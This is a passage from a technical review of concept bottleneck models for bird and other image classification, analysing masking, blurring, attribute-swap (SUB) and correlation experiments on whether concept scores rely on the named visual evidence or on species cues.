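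This objection applies less to the hidden-tail photograph, because the unfamiliarity of a mask can hardly explain why a score stays high after the evidence for it is gone, though it can explain a change in the score. A score that doesn't change when the named part is masked is therefore more informative than one that changes equally under every mask.

### Blurring parts of birds

The test by Saralajew and colleagues produced such unresponsive scores. For concepts that the class-level labels mark as present, they blurred the body part each concept names and compared the drop in the concept score with the drops from blurring a random area and from blurring an unrelated part. They ran the test on a CEM and on the most constrained of their single-patch networks.

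The table shows the average drops and the share of cases in which blurring the named part changed the predicted species. The paper reports the drop for the named part and its difference from each control, so the control values in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| Model | Named part | Random area | Unrelated part | Species changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 0.034 | 0.017 | 0.031 | 19.4% |
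| Single-patch network | 0.437 | 0.082 | 0.284 | 29.1% |

Blurring the named part would typically lower a CEM score of 0.97 to about 0.94, so a user would still read the concept as present. This drop is 0.017 larger than the drop from blurring a random area, but only 0.003 larger than the drop from blurring an unrelated part. The unrelated part is the stricter comparison, because a random area may contain little of the bird.

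Meanwhile, the CEM's predicted species changed in almost a fifth of cases. This is possible because its label predictor receives the concept vectors, which can change while the scores stay almost the same. A user who checked the scores to find out why the predicted species had changed would see hardly any difference. In another test, Saralajew and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the CEM's concept scores alone. It identified 69.7% of species correctly, compared with 76.9% for the CEM, so the vectors evidently contain information that the scores lack.

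The 19.4% figure needs some caution because the paper does not report how often the control masks changed the predicted species. Jain and colleagues' results suggest that some of these changes would have happened wherever the blur was placed. The small drops in the concept scores don't depend on that figure.

Blurring also removes less information than covering does. A blurred leg blends into the background, but a blurred belly keeps roughly the same colour, and many CUB concepts are about colour. Some of the CEM's scores may have stayed high because blurring left the evidence visible. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the same kind of blurring had a large effect on the single-patch network.

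### Why the two rows are not on the same scale

The ratio of the two drops, 0.437 to 0.034, does not show that the single-patch network is 13 times as sensitive to the named part, and Saralajew and colleagues warn against comparing the drops this way. Most importantly, the two models' scores are different quantities. The models also have different backbones, the photographs are cropped differently, and the test covers 69,228 image–concept pairs for one model and 25,994 for the other.

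The CEM's scores are probabilities between 0 and 1. The single-patch network's scores are cosine similarities between −1 and 1, which measure how well a patch's features match a learned direction for the concept. During training, this network also converts its scores to probabilities with a sigmoid function. The sigmoid's slope is between about 0.20 and 0.25 over the cosine's range, so a drop of 0.437 in the cosine lowers the probability by only about 0.1. Comparing probabilities would shrink the apparent ratio from 13 to about 3, but that comparison would not be fair either, because the network's probabilities can only lie between 0.27 and 0.73.

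Squashing can also hide changes in the CEM. If the value before squashing falls from 1 to −1, the probability drops from 0.73 to 0.27. If it falls by the same amount from 6 to 4, the probability only drops from 0.998 to 0.982. A very confident predictor can lose a good deal of evidence while its score barely changes. Measuring the drops before squashing would show whether this happens in the CEM. Either way, the final score that a user reads still indicates a part that is no longer clearly visible.

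The valid comparison is between columns in the same row. In the single-patch network, blurring the named part lowers the score about five times as much as blurring a random area, so the scores clearly depend on particular places in the image. But blurring the named part lowers the score only about one and a half times as much as blurring an unrelated part.

The results for individual parts help to explain this. When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the head, the scores of head concepts fell by 0.755 on average. When they blurred other parts, the scores of the matching concepts fell by only 0.135. The network scores many of those concepts from the head, so their scores also fall when the "unrelated" part is the head. The overall average of 0.437 overstates how much the scores depend on the named part for most of the bird.

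### Is a small change good or bad?

The two groups disagree about how to interpret the CEM and ProbCBM results in Raman and colleagues' masking test. On CUB, as Saralajew and colleagues note, masking changed neither model's results by more than 0.035, whether the mask covered the named part or a different one. The standard CBM's results changed by about 0.11 in both cases. Raman and colleagues see the smaller changes partly as an improvement, since a predictor that respects locality should ignore irrelevant masks. Saralajew and colleagues see them as a sign that the scores are insensitive to the evidence, which agrees with their own result for the CEM.

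Raman and colleagues' interpretation is correct for irrelevant masks taken alone, but it is incomplete. A predictor that gives "black leg" a score of 0.3 for every image detects nothing, yet it gets a perfect result of 0 on irrelevant masking, locality leakage, and locality intervention. Its relevant masking is also 0, and this is the only one of the four results that shows the failure.

The relevant measure is how much more a score changes when a mask covers the named part than when it covers something else. A large change when the named part is masked is not enough by itself, because a fragile network's scores change a lot under any mask. Three hypothetical predictors illustrate this.

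| Predictor | Named part covered | Other part covered | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Insensitive | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Grounded | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.28 |

The insensitive predictor does better than the fragile one on irrelevant masking and worse on relevant masking, but neither depends particularly on the named part. On CUB, the standard CBM resembles the fragile predictor and the CEM resembles the insensitive one. Switching from the CBM to the CEM makes concept scores more stable but no more dependent on the named part.

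The two groups agree about label-free CBMs. Raman and colleagues found that these models respond little to either kind of mask on CUB, and took this as evidence that the models use features outside the local region. Saralajew and colleagues cite a similar finding from *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, where label-free scores kept 87% to 90% of their value after the researchers deleted the concept's region. If low sensitivity to the named part counts against label-free models, it should also count against the CEM and ProbCBM.

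Raman and colleagues describe the gap between relevant and irrelevant masking on COCO as larger for ProbCBM than for the standard CBM, but their figures give a difference of 0.016 for ProbCBM and 0.049 for the CBM. ProbCBM shows the larger contrast only if one divides the relevant change by the irrelevant change instead of subtracting.

The difference penalises models whose scores cover a narrow range, while the ratio can be large even when both changes are too small for a user to notice. The difference is more useful to someone reading the scores, because it shows how much a score would move if the object were removed. On COCO, ProbCBM is not an improvement by that measure.

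A test that hides only the background has the same problem. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) treats a small drop in accuracy after this masking as a sign of robustness. On CUB, concept accuracy fell from 90.8% to 85.3% for a standard CBM and from 91.5% to 86.1% for a CEM, a relative loss of about 6% for each. Species accuracy fell much further, from 65.3% to 36.0% for the CBM and from 68.8% to 35.4% for the CEM.

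If these models use the usual 112 concepts, a loss of 5.5 points means about six more wrong concepts per photograph. That may be enough to confuse similar species and would help to explain the collapse in species accuracy. As with the other tests, this loss is hard to interpret on its own. A predictor that ignores the background because it looks at the leg would lose little accuracy, but so would one that recognises the species from the head. Telling them apart would require hiding the leg as well and comparing the two losses.

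## Does the score follow the attribute when only the attribute changes?

Changing only the colour of a bird's legs tests a concept predictor more directly than hiding them. When the legs are hidden, the image no longer shows their colour, so guessing it from the species is reasonable. When the legs are visible but recoloured, they indicate one colour and the rest of the bird indicates another, so the concept score shows which evidence the predictor follows. This test also avoids using a mask, which can disturb the network.

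Images in which only the attribute changes are hard to get. Blue jays with yellow crowns do not exist, so researchers have to generate images of them, use simpler scenes they can control, or look for natural exceptions in the data.

### How SUB swaps one attribute

Bader and colleagues built SUB with FLUX.1-dev, a diffusion model that generates images from text prompts by starting with random noise and removing a little at each step until an image remains. A prompt alone is often not enough to produce a bird with an unusual attribute. For example, when the prompt asks for a blue jay with a yellow crown, FLUX may draw an ordinary blue jay.

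Their method, Tied Diffusion Guidance, therefore generates two images together. One prompt asks for a blue jay with a yellow crown. The other asks for any bird with a yellow crown, which is much easier to draw. Both images start from the same noise, and each step works as follows:

1. The diffusion model predicts which noise to remove from each image.
2. The method compares the two predictions point by point.
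3. At the share η of points where the predictions differ least, both images get the average of the two. At all other points, each image keeps its own prediction.

The share η shrinks as the images take shape. If t runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (finished image), then

η(t) = 1 when t > t_max

η(t) = ((t − t_min) / (t_max − t_min))^10 when t_min ≤ t ≤ t_max

η(t) = 0 when t < t_min.

At first the two images are identical, so the easier prompt helps establish the yellow crown. After t_max, the tenth power quickly weakens the link between the images, and halfway to t_min the share is only about 0.001. The first image can then develop into a blue jay, and the method discards the second.

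Bader and colleagues set t_min to 0.2 and t_max to 0.9 for colours and shapes. For patterns, which were the hardest to change, they used a t_max of 0.6, which kept the images fully tied for longer. For shapes and patterns, the second prompt also names a suitable species, such as a brown thrasher for a spotted breast.

### Filtering and human checks

To keep only species that FLUX draws reliably, the researchers generated 20 images of each CUB species and selected the 33 for which an existing bird classifier recognised all 20. They also needed attributes that a machine could check, so they tested a visual question-answering model on CUB and kept the 45 attributes it identified with at least 90% accuracy.

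They then generated 500 images for each pairing of a species with a new attribute. They used the question-answering model to discard images without the intended attribute, and kept the 50 images per pairing in which the model was most confident. They dropped pairings with fewer than 50 acceptable images, which left 831 pairings.

Four volunteers checked 40 random images per attribute to see whether the bird showed the new attribute and whether it had changed greatly in other ways. After the researchers removed unreliable attributes and species-attribute pairs, SUB contained 38,400 images, with 50 for each of the 768 remaining pairs, covering 32 attributes.

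The new attributes are easy to see. Based on the volunteers' ratings, label accuracy was 98.9% for the 17 attributes that SUB shares with the usual 112 CUB concepts. This figure is slightly optimistic because Bader and colleagues used the same study for filtering, but people in a separate labeling task still identified the new attribute 94.0% of the time.

The generated images preserve the original species less reliably than they show the new attribute. Volunteers recognised 27 of the 33 species more than half the time, but only ten more than 90% of the time. Bader and colleagues accept this because the new attribute is still correct. But if a generated grebe no longer looks like a grebe, a predictor that relies on the species is less likely to predict a grebe's usual attributes. SUB may then understate how much the predictor relies on species.

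### How often do CBMs detect the new attribute?

The main results cover the 17 shared attributes. The table shows how often each model detected the new attribute and how often it correctly stopped predicting the old one. The last column gives concept accuracy on ordinary CUB photographs. All values are percentages.

| Model | New attribute detected | Removed attribute no longer predicted | Concept accuracy on CUB |
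|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, independent, class-level labels | 40.8 | 51.6 | 96.7 |
| CBM, joint, class-level labels | 34.3 | 54.0 | 96.9 |
| CBM, independent, instance-level labels | 32.8 | 73.6 | 85.3 |
| CBM, joint, instance-level labels | 27.1 | 67.1 | 86.0 |
| CEM | 45.7 | 87.2 | 81.3 |
| Separate network for each concept | 0.39 | 100.0 | 79.4 |
| People | 94.0 | 96.8 | 82.5 |

The two standard CBMs almost always predict concepts correctly on CUB, but they miss most of the new attributes that people identify easily. High concept accuracy on familiar species therefore does not reliably predict how well a CBM handles a new combination of attributes.

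Bader and colleagues also stress that every CBM detects the new attribute less often than chance, which they put at 50%. This comparison is misleading because the correct prediction in all of these cases is "present". A predictor that ignored the image and predicted "present" for a random 20% of concepts would detect 20% of new attributes and correctly mark 80% of removed ones as absent. A coin flip reaches 50% only by predicting "present" for half of all attributes, including half of those a bird lacks.

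The separate networks detected almost no new attributes but never predicted a removed one, as one would expect if they nearly always predict "absent". Their score of 79.4% on CUB is consistent with this, since such a predictor would score about 80% if a fifth of the labels were "present". Their score of 0.39% is therefore not evidence that they use the wrong part of the bird.

CBMs trained on soft labels, which reflect how confident the annotators were, show a milder version of the same pattern. They detected between 5.8% and 12.9% of new attributes and stopped detecting between 91.6% and 94.0% of removed ones. Bader and colleagues acknowledge that some models may simply tend to predict "absent".

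The independent CBM's 40.8% may show some sensitivity to the new attribute. On CUB photographs, it was wrong about the tested attributes only 4.1% of the time, so it rarely predicts one that the labels mark as absent. It predicted the new attribute far more often on SUB. The crown's new colour could explain this, but so could a general tendency to predict more attributes on generated images. Separating these explanations requires knowing how often the model predicts a third value, such as "red crown" on the jay whose crown is now yellow. Bader and colleagues do not report this.

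### Predictions of the removed attribute

If a concept predictor still predicts "blue crown" for a jay with a yellow crown, that is stronger evidence that it relies on the wrong cue. A tendency to predict "absent" would make this error less common. The visible crown contradicts the prediction, so the prediction must be based on something else, such as the blue back or the species as a whole.

The independent CBM still predicted the removed attribute in 48.4% of cases and the joint CBM in 46.0%, and both predicted it more often than the new attribute. People made this error in 3.2% of cases, but they chose from a list of options for the body part, while the CBMs scored each concept separately.

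With instance-level labels, the error rate fell to 26.4% for the independent CBM and 32.9% for the joint one. These models also detected fewer new attributes, so part of the improvement may come from predicting "absent" more often. This probably does not explain all of it, because the rate of predicting the removed attribute fell more than the rate of predicting the new one in both models. Some improvement from instance-level labels is plausible, since training on class-level labels favours memorising each species' attributes.

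The CEM has the best balance, with 45.7% for the new attribute and 12.8% for the removed one. However, its concept accuracy on CUB was about ten points lower than that of the CEM in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, so it is unclear whether a CEM with more typical accuracy would do as well on SUB.

Bader and colleagues conclude that these models infer concepts from the predicted species. The removed-attribute errors support the broader claim that the scores often depend on something other than the named attribute. A predictor that inferred crown colour from the blue feathers next to the crown would make the same errors without recognising the species. Comparing every concept score with the species' usual list of concepts would help to separate these explanations. Bader and colleagues describe one blue jay whose scores matched that list exactly, but they do not report how common such matches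 are.

### CLIP, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP

Bader and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which some newer CBMs use to score concepts. These models do not readily give yes-or-no answers, so each had to choose the phrase that best fitted the image from all the options for a body part plus "none". Random choice would select the new attribute 9.3% of the time and avoid the removed one 90.7% of the time.

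| Model | New attribute chosen | Removed attribute not chosen |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 39.2 | 73.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 45.5 | 73.2 |
| SigLIP B/16 | 45.2 | 77.5 |
| SigLIP 400m/16 | 45.7 | 81.7 |
| SigLIP2 B/16 | 40.0 | 76.6 |
| EVA-CLIP | 46.8 | 77.6 |
| People | 92.4 | 97.3 |

All six models chose the new attribute at least four times as often as chance, so they do respond to it. They also chose the removed attribute in 18% to 27% of cases, two to three times as often as chance, so the species or the rest of the bird evidently influences their choice too. These percentages are not comparable with those for the CBMs, because these models had to choose one option and could not predict both the old and the new attribute.

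### Comparing the old value with the new one

A ranking test avoids the problem of models that favour "absent", because it checks only whether "yellow crown" now scores higher than "blue crown". A predictor that gives low scores to every concept can still pass.

*What You See Is What You Certify* (Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to 29 of the attributes in SUB and compared three models. The joint reader is a single network that scores 278 attributes from the whole bird, much like an ordinary concept predictor. The isolated readers are separate networks for the head, wings, body, tail and legs, and each receives only a crop of its region. APN-lite learns a pattern for each attribute and searches the image for it. All three learned from class-level attribute values.

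The researchers also ran this comparison on real photographs, where the species' usual value should normally score higher. The differences in the last column are calculated from their figures.

| Model | New value ranked higher on SUB | Same value ranked higher on real photographs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reader | 44.4% | 15.8% | 28.6 |
| Isolated readers | 55.9% | 13.9% | 42.0 |
| APN-lite | 60.1% | 31.6% | 28.5 |

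The joint reader responds to the swap, since the new value wins almost three times as often on SUB as on real photographs. A fixed cut-off misses much of this response, because the reader's score for the new value reached 0.5 on only 20.0% of SUB images. But the old value still wins on more than half of the SUB images, and a general bias toward "absent" cannot explain that.

APN-lite has the highest score on SUB, but it also ranks the wrong value higher on almost a third of real photographs. The difference between the two rates is no larger than the joint reader's. Much of APN-lite's apparent lead on head attributes comes from eye colour, where it ranks the substituted colour higher on 77.5% of SUB images but also on 65.8% of real photographs.

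The isolated readers' scores changed most, but they still scored the old value at least as high as the new one on about 44% of images. The new value scored higher 71.9% of the time for attributes outside the head, but only 33.2% of the time for head attributes. The head reader takes the whole head as input, so it can still predict the eye colour from the bill or face.

### Is the generated image itself the problem?

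A CBM trained on photographs might do worse on any image generated by FLUX. Bader and colleagues do not report how the CBMs perform on generated birds with no attribute swapped, so the fall from about 96% on CUB to 41% on SUB may partly reflect the change from photographs to generated images.

Ngo and colleagues avoid this problem by using FunnyBirds, a dataset of cartoon birds assembled from interchangeable parts, because the same software draws the training and test images. Each of its 50 classes combines five parts in a different way. The researchers withheld ten classes from training but made sure that every version of every part still appeared in the remaining classes, so only the combinations were new.

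On familiar classes, a joint CBM identified between 94% and 99% of parts correctly, depending on the part. On new combinations of parts, its accuracy fell to 81% for wings, 77% for eyes, 72% for beaks and 26% for tails. Predictors given only a crop of each part stayed at 98% or above, so the parts were still easy to identify. This is strong evidence that new combinations cause errors even when the style of the images stays the same.

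The evidence about what the joint CBM uses instead is weaker. In 75% of its errors, it chose a version that usually accompanies another of the bird's parts, but 60% would be expected just from how common each version is. Hiding one part made the model only 5.5 percentage points less likely, on average, to give another part the version that usually accompanies the hidden part. The model may combine several weak cues, in which case hiding any one would have little effect.

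A similar failure occurs with real traffic signs. A joint CBM identified the symbol correctly on 98% of signs with familiar combinations of shape, colour, symbol and text, but on only 30% of signs with new combinations. Of the wrong symbols it predicted, 84% had appeared with the same frame in training, compared with the 18% expected from how common the symbols are. But models that were given only the centre of the sign identified just 38% of the symbols in new combinations, so many of these symbols are hard to recognise even without the frame.

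### How strong must a correlation be?

In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) studied how strongly two concepts must be correlated before a network confuses them. They generated images with two to four simple 3D objects and used six shapes as the concepts. They varied the correlation between the torus (a ring) and the icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles) in the training images, then tested the networks on images where the shapes were uncorrelated.

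Accuracy stayed high throughout for the torus, but for the icosphere it fell once the correlation reached about 0.9, or at lower correlations when there was less training data. Apparently, the network can learn to tell the shapes apart even when only a small share of images show one without the other, as long as it sees enough of those images.

The researchers then trained networks on data where two shapes always appeared together. When the pair was a torus and an icosphere, accuracy was 99.5% for the torus and 43.1% for the icosphere. If images contain two, three or four different shapes equally often, any two given shapes are both present or both absent in 44.4% of images (this calculation is not in the paper). A predictor that gives the same answer for the icosphere as for the torus would therefore score about 44%, so this network was probably doing almost exactly that.

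When spheres and icospheres always appeared together, accuracy was about 72% for both, which suggests that the network relied on a mixture of their features rather than only those of the easier shape. Accuracy also fell for shapes outside the correlated pair. When cubes always appeared with toruses, accuracy fell to 44.0% for cubes and also fell to 77.2% for cylinders, probably because the network uses similar features for cubes and cylinders.

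Heidemann and colleagues tried two remedies. Training a separate network for each concept raised the cylinder figure by 21 points but did little for the cube, since its labels still matched those of the torus. Giving more weight to images that contained only one of the two correlated shapes did help with that pair. At a correlation of 0.94, it raised accuracy from 71.9% to 80.6% for the icosphere and, in a similar test with cones, from 75.6% to 83.2% for the cube. This remedy needs at least some images that contain one shape without the other.

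For each pair of concepts in CUB, the researchers compared accuracy on images where both were present or both absent with accuracy on images where only one was present. The gap was largest for strongly correlated pairs. This is consistent with the predictor for one concept relying on evidence of the other. But because the labels are class-level, the images with only one of the two concepts come from particular species, which may be harder to recognise.

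Comparing concepts in pairs also gives an incomplete picture. Only 119 of the 5,095 CUB pairs that could be evaluated had a correlation above 0.6, but several concepts together can identify a species and so determine all the others. Heidemann and colleagues encountered this limit with German traffic signs. The network was about equally accurate on "number 1" whether or not "number 2" was also present, which suggested that it had learned the digit properly. Yet in example images, the score for "number 1" barely changed when they erased the 1 but did change when they erased the 2.

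### Changing the background and keeping the bird

Koh and colleagues instead kept the bird the same and changed its background. They cut the birds out of CUB photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In training, each species always appeared against one type of background, so all robins might be against the sky, for example. In testing, they shuffled the background types among the species.

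A standard network without concepts misidentified 62.7% of the birds, while the three kinds of CBM misidentified between 48.2% and 49.6%. The standard network had been the most accurate on ordinary CUB photographs, so training on concepts evidently reduced reliance on the background. Koh and colleagues attribute this to several species sharing each concept, so that "black wing" appears in front of many backgrounds while each species appears in front of only one.

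The CBMs still got about 7% of concepts wrong, compared with about 3% for CBMs trained and tested on ordinary CUB photographs. That is roughly eight wrong concepts per bird instead of four, out of 112. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and do not expect every set of concepts to give the same protection.

This test, like those that hide the background, cannot reveal a predictor that infers leg colour from the head. Sharing concepts among species also protects less against cues on the bird itself than against cues in the background. Heidemann and colleagues list blue foreheads with blue crowns, and yellow bellies with yellow underparts, among the most strongly correlated concepts in CUB, and these pairs tend to occur together whatever the background.

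## How do concept labels teach the wrong evidence?

A concept predictor learns whatever lowers its error on the labels. With class-level labels, it can lower that error by identifying the species and predicting that species' usual concepts, and it doesn't need to recognise species especially well.

### What would a species lookup score?

Take a network that names the right species in 77% of photographs and then copies out that species' list of concepts. In those photographs every concept is correct. In the other 23%, it copies the list of a wrong species, which will usually resemble the right one. If the two lists agree on 80% of concepts, which is an assumption, concept accuracy is

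0.77 × 1 + 0.23 × 0.80 = 0.954.

Saralajew and colleagues trained a CEM that reached 76.9% species accuracy and 94.9% concept accuracy. The lookup does about as well without inspecting any concepts.

Concept accuracy depends only weakly on the assumed agreement between species. It would be 93.1% with 70% agreement and 97.7% with 90% agreement. If a fifth of the concepts are present on average, even two species picked at random should agree on at least 68% of them, because most concepts are absent in both.

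### Do the labels describe the photographs?

Saralajew and colleagues also found that the class-level labels match what a crowd worker recorded for the individual photograph in about 82% of image–concept pairs, which leaves about 20 conflicts per photograph. Koh and colleagues had said it was mostly true that all birds of a species share the same concept values, with exceptions for hidden parts and for differences of sex and age.

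According to the audit, the conflicts arise for three reasons. Some attributes typical of a species are hidden in a given photograph. Majority voting removes variation within a species, such as the plumage of the less photographed sex. Annotators also make mistakes. For example, one worker recorded belly and tail attributes for a photograph that shows only the head.

Majority voting can even remove an attribute that every annotator saw. Suppose ten workers each describe the belly in a different photograph of one species, and four call it red, three rufous and three orange. No colour has a majority, so the class-level labels mark all three as absent, which conflicts with all ten photographs.

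Hidden parts can explain only about a third of the disagreement, so they are probably not the largest cause. In about 65% of the conflicts, the annotator saw an attribute that the class-level label marks as absent, and a hidden part normally produces the opposite conflict. Hesitant annotators are not the main cause either, because agreement rises only to 84% when Saralajew and colleagues keep just the annotations with the highest certainty, about 55% of the total.

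A predictor that reported exactly what the annotators saw would score about 82% against the class-level labels, whereas standard CBMs score about 95%. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a predictor can score well above 82% only by predicting typical attributes that the photograph does not show. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because some conflicts between the annotations and the class-level labels are annotators' mistakes. If a worker labels a rufous belly red but the majority vote for the class is rufous, a predictor that identifies the colour correctly will match the class-level label.

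But a fully grounded predictor could reach 95% only if about 13 of the 18 percentage points of disagreement were mistakes of this kind. That is hard to believe, because the most confident annotations conflict almost as often as the rest. Some of the accuracy above 82% therefore almost certainly comes from cues to the species.

The same networks score much lower when tested against the annotations of individual photographs. Concept accuracy fell from 94.6% to 81.1% for a joint CBM trained on class-level labels, and from 94.9% to 81.2% for the CEM. Giving every photograph the concept list of its correct species would score 82%, so neither network described individual birds more accurately than that list does.

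Their outputs also resemble such entries. Saralajew and colleagues rounded the CEM's concept scores to 0 or 1 and searched for the species with the most similar list. On average, that list differed from the CEM's output in only 3.9 of the 112 concepts, whereas an annotator's record of a photograph differs from the list for the bird's own species in about 20. A pure lookup would differ in none, so the CEM comes close to a lookup but is not purely one. The blue jay that Bader and colleagues describe, whose predicted concepts matched the usual list exactly, looks like an extreme case of a common pattern.

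### How much do the recorded concepts reveal about the species?

If a CBM identifies bird species through concepts alone, a classifier given the concepts people recorded should identify species about as accurately. Saralajew and colleagues tested this by training logistic regression, a small neural network and boosted decision trees on the per-image annotations, without the photographs. The neural network did best, with 37.5% accuracy, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. The CBM and CEM trained on class-level labels reached 72.6% and 76.9%.

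A concept predictor could legitimately exceed 37.5% by reading visible attributes more reliably than one crowd worker. All 200 class-level lists are different, so a flawless record of each bird's typical attributes would identify every species. The low figure therefore reflects hidden parts and annotation errors as well as how informative the concepts are. A predictor's score can also reflect how curved a bill is, while an annotation records only whether it is curved. The classifiers also had little data, since the usual split has about 24 training photographs per species.

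Saralajew and colleagues treat the figure as the centre of a range without exact limits. A species accuracy of 45% would fall within that range. An accuracy of 73% is a good reason to look for other sources of information, but it does not show that the concept scores are ungrounded.

Training on per-image annotations narrowed the gap. The CBM's species accuracy fell to 58.2% and the CEM's to 67.5%, both still far above 37.5%. Joint training may account for some of the remaining gap, since the species error also affects the scores.

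### Why the head stands in for other parts

The labels determine which evidence a predictor learns to use. Suppose a species has a black tail and a distinctive head. All of its 100 training photographs show the head, but only 60 show the tail. One predictor for "black tail" outputs "present" when a photograph shows a black tail, and another does so when it shows the head.

| Labels for "black tail" | Tail predictor correct | Head predictor correct |
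|---|---|---|
| Class-level | 60 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Per image, "absent" if the tail is hidden | 100 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Per image, hidden tails left out | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Hidden tails left out, 20 birds with the same head and a pale tail added | 80 of 80 | 60 of 80 |

Class-level labels penalise a predictor that correctly relies on the tail to detect a tail concept, because a bird gets its class's tail label even when its tail is hidden. Leaving out the cases where the tail is hidden removes this penalty, but training could still settle on the head if it predicts the label as well as the tail does. The tail becomes the better predictor when some birds have the usual head and an unusual tail.

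Saralajew and colleagues found this preference for the head in the single-patch network trained on class-level labels. They trained another version on instance-level labels for comparison. The table shows how often the patch was within about 34 pixels of the named part in an image 224 pixels wide.

| Part named by the concept | Class-level labels | Instance-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
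| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wings | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Legs | 3% | 4% |

The success rate for head concepts was 4.4 times the rate for body concepts with class-level labels, and 1.3 times with instance-level labels. Some of that drop came from a lower success rate for head concepts, but the ratio would still have fallen to 1.7 if that rate had stayed at 80%.

Better labels clearly helped with the body and wings, but not with the tail and legs. A patch placed at random would fall close enough to a part near the centre of the image about 7% of the time (this calculation is not in the paper). With instance-level labels, the tail result is about equal to that rate, and the leg result is below it.

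Instance-level labels gave a small improvement on a stricter test. The test uses pairs of concepts that name the same attribute on different parts, such as a black wing and a black tail, and checks whether the patch is closer to the right part than to the other one. The network succeeded 51.9% of the time with class-level labels and 56.9% with instance-level labels, where chance is 50%.

Saralajew and colleagues changed more than the labels. In the instance-level version, they also gave less weight to uncertain annotations, down to a tenth for attributes that the annotator could not observe, and some of the improvement may come from this weighting. They scored each network only on concepts it had correctly predicted as present, so the two columns cover different sets of pairs.

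The blurring results for the network trained on class-level labels fit the same explanation, since its scores depended on the named part much more for head concepts than for other concepts. Saralajew and colleagues did not blur parts for the network trained on instance-level labels, so we don't know whether its scores for body and wing concepts would fall more than the class-level network's. In Bader and colleagues' test with swapped attributes, CBMs trained on instance-level labels did predict the removed attribute less often.

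### When other concepts give the answer away

Even if every photograph is labeled accurately, a concept predictor can learn the wrong evidence when attributes occur together. Raman and colleagues prove that some predictor can infer the target concept using s clues from other concepts with an error of at most α + (1 − β)^s, if each clue occurs in at least a share β of images and is wrong in at most a share α of those.

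For ten clues that each occur in 30% of images and are 95% reliable, the bound is

0.05 + 0.7^10 ≈ 0.05 + 0.028 = 0.078.

Raman and colleagues prove this by constructing the predictor. It checks the clues in a fixed order and gives the answer indicated by the first one it finds. If it finds none, it answers "absent". They calculate the probability of finding none by multiplying the probabilities that each clue is missing, which is valid only if the clues occur independently. They also assume that each clue is equally reliable whether or not the earlier ones were missing. The theorem states neither assumption.

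Without them, the bound can fail badly. Suppose the ten clues are copies of one another, so that 70% of images contain none of them, and that in those images the target is present half the time. Any predictor restricted to the clues then has an error of at least

0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.365,

which is far above 0.078.

Full independence causes a different problem, which is that the clues must all point to the same answer. If one clue indicated "present" and another "absent", both would appear in 9% of images, and one of them would be wrong each time. But two clues that are 95% reliable and occur in 30% of images can together be wrong in at most 3% of images. Since at least one of the ten clues appears in 97% of images, the answer they share is nearly always correct, and a predictor that always gave it would meet the theorem's bound without using any clues.

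A weaker bound, which is not in the paper, doesn't require independence. The error of the constructed predictor is at most α times the average number of clues per image, plus the share of images with no clue. Suppose α is 0.05 and three clues each occur in 30% of images but never together. This bound is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.145, whereas the theorem's formula gives 0.393. Depending on how clues overlap, a target can be much harder or much easier to infer than the formula suggests, so one has to measure the overlap in the dataset.

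Experiments suggest that training does produce concept predictors that rely on the wrong evidence. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) used images of coloured handwritten digits, with the digit and the colour as concepts. The concept accuracy of concept embedding models (CEMs) rose as the colour matched the digit in a larger share of images. The paper explains that a model can then predict the digit from the colour. Concept accuracy can therefore rise even when a model uses worse evidence.

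Ordinary test images don't reveal the problem because they contain the same correlations as the training images. Heidemann and colleagues trained a network on images in which two shapes, the torus and the icosphere, had a correlation of 0.89. The network often failed to recognise the icosphere in images where the shapes were uncorrelated, but its accuracy on test images with the original correlation did not reveal this.

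The threshold of about 0.9 that Heidemann and colleagues found with their full dataset may not hold for other methods and data. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activations, became worse at identifying concepts once correlations exceeded 0.5. These probes were not CBMs, however.

### Does a greater variety of combinations help?

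If correlated concepts are the problem, training on images with more combinations of concepts should reduce it. Raman and colleagues tested this in the 2025 journal version of their paper, which extends their earlier experiment with shapes to CUB and COCO photographs. They kept between 25% and 100% of the concept combinations in each training set and discarded images with the other combinations.

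They then measured locality intervention, the largest difference in score between images with the same concept label, and this time averaged it over the concepts. It fell on all three datasets as the number of combinations grew. With half of the combinations, it was 0.06 for images of eight shapes and 0.14 for CUB and COCO.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of more varied combinations from the effect of more images. Eight shapes that can each be a triangle or a square allow 256 combinations, and the full training set has 1,024 images, or about four per combination. Keeping half of the combinations also leaves about half of the images. A comparison that kept the number of images fixed would show how much of the benefit comes from variety.

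Raman and colleagues do not say whether they used the usual class-level labels for CUB. If they did, their CUB result has a more basic weakness. Each species would have exactly one combination of concept labels, so removing half of the combinations would remove half of the species. Putting them back would add species, but a predictor could still recognise each species and look up its single list of concepts. Locality intervention would not reveal this lookup, because a predictor that recognised every species correctly would give identical scores to all photographs with the same concept label and so get a perfect 0.

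The finding is more convincing for the shapes, where each object can vary independently of the others. For photographs, researchers need to check separately which part of the image the predictor uses.

### Playing cards and chest x-rays

*Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2024) makes this check on images of playing cards. Each image shows three cards of varying position, size and rotation on a random background. The concepts are the individual cards, such as "four of clubs", and the label is the type of poker hand. A card is labeled as present only if it is visible, so hidden parts and wrong labels cannot affect the result.

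They made three versions with 10,000 images each. In the first, three cards are drawn at random from the full deck. In the second, all types of hand are equally common, so some cards occur together more often than others. The third, the class-level version, uses only 11 different cards, and each of its six hands always consists of the same three cards.

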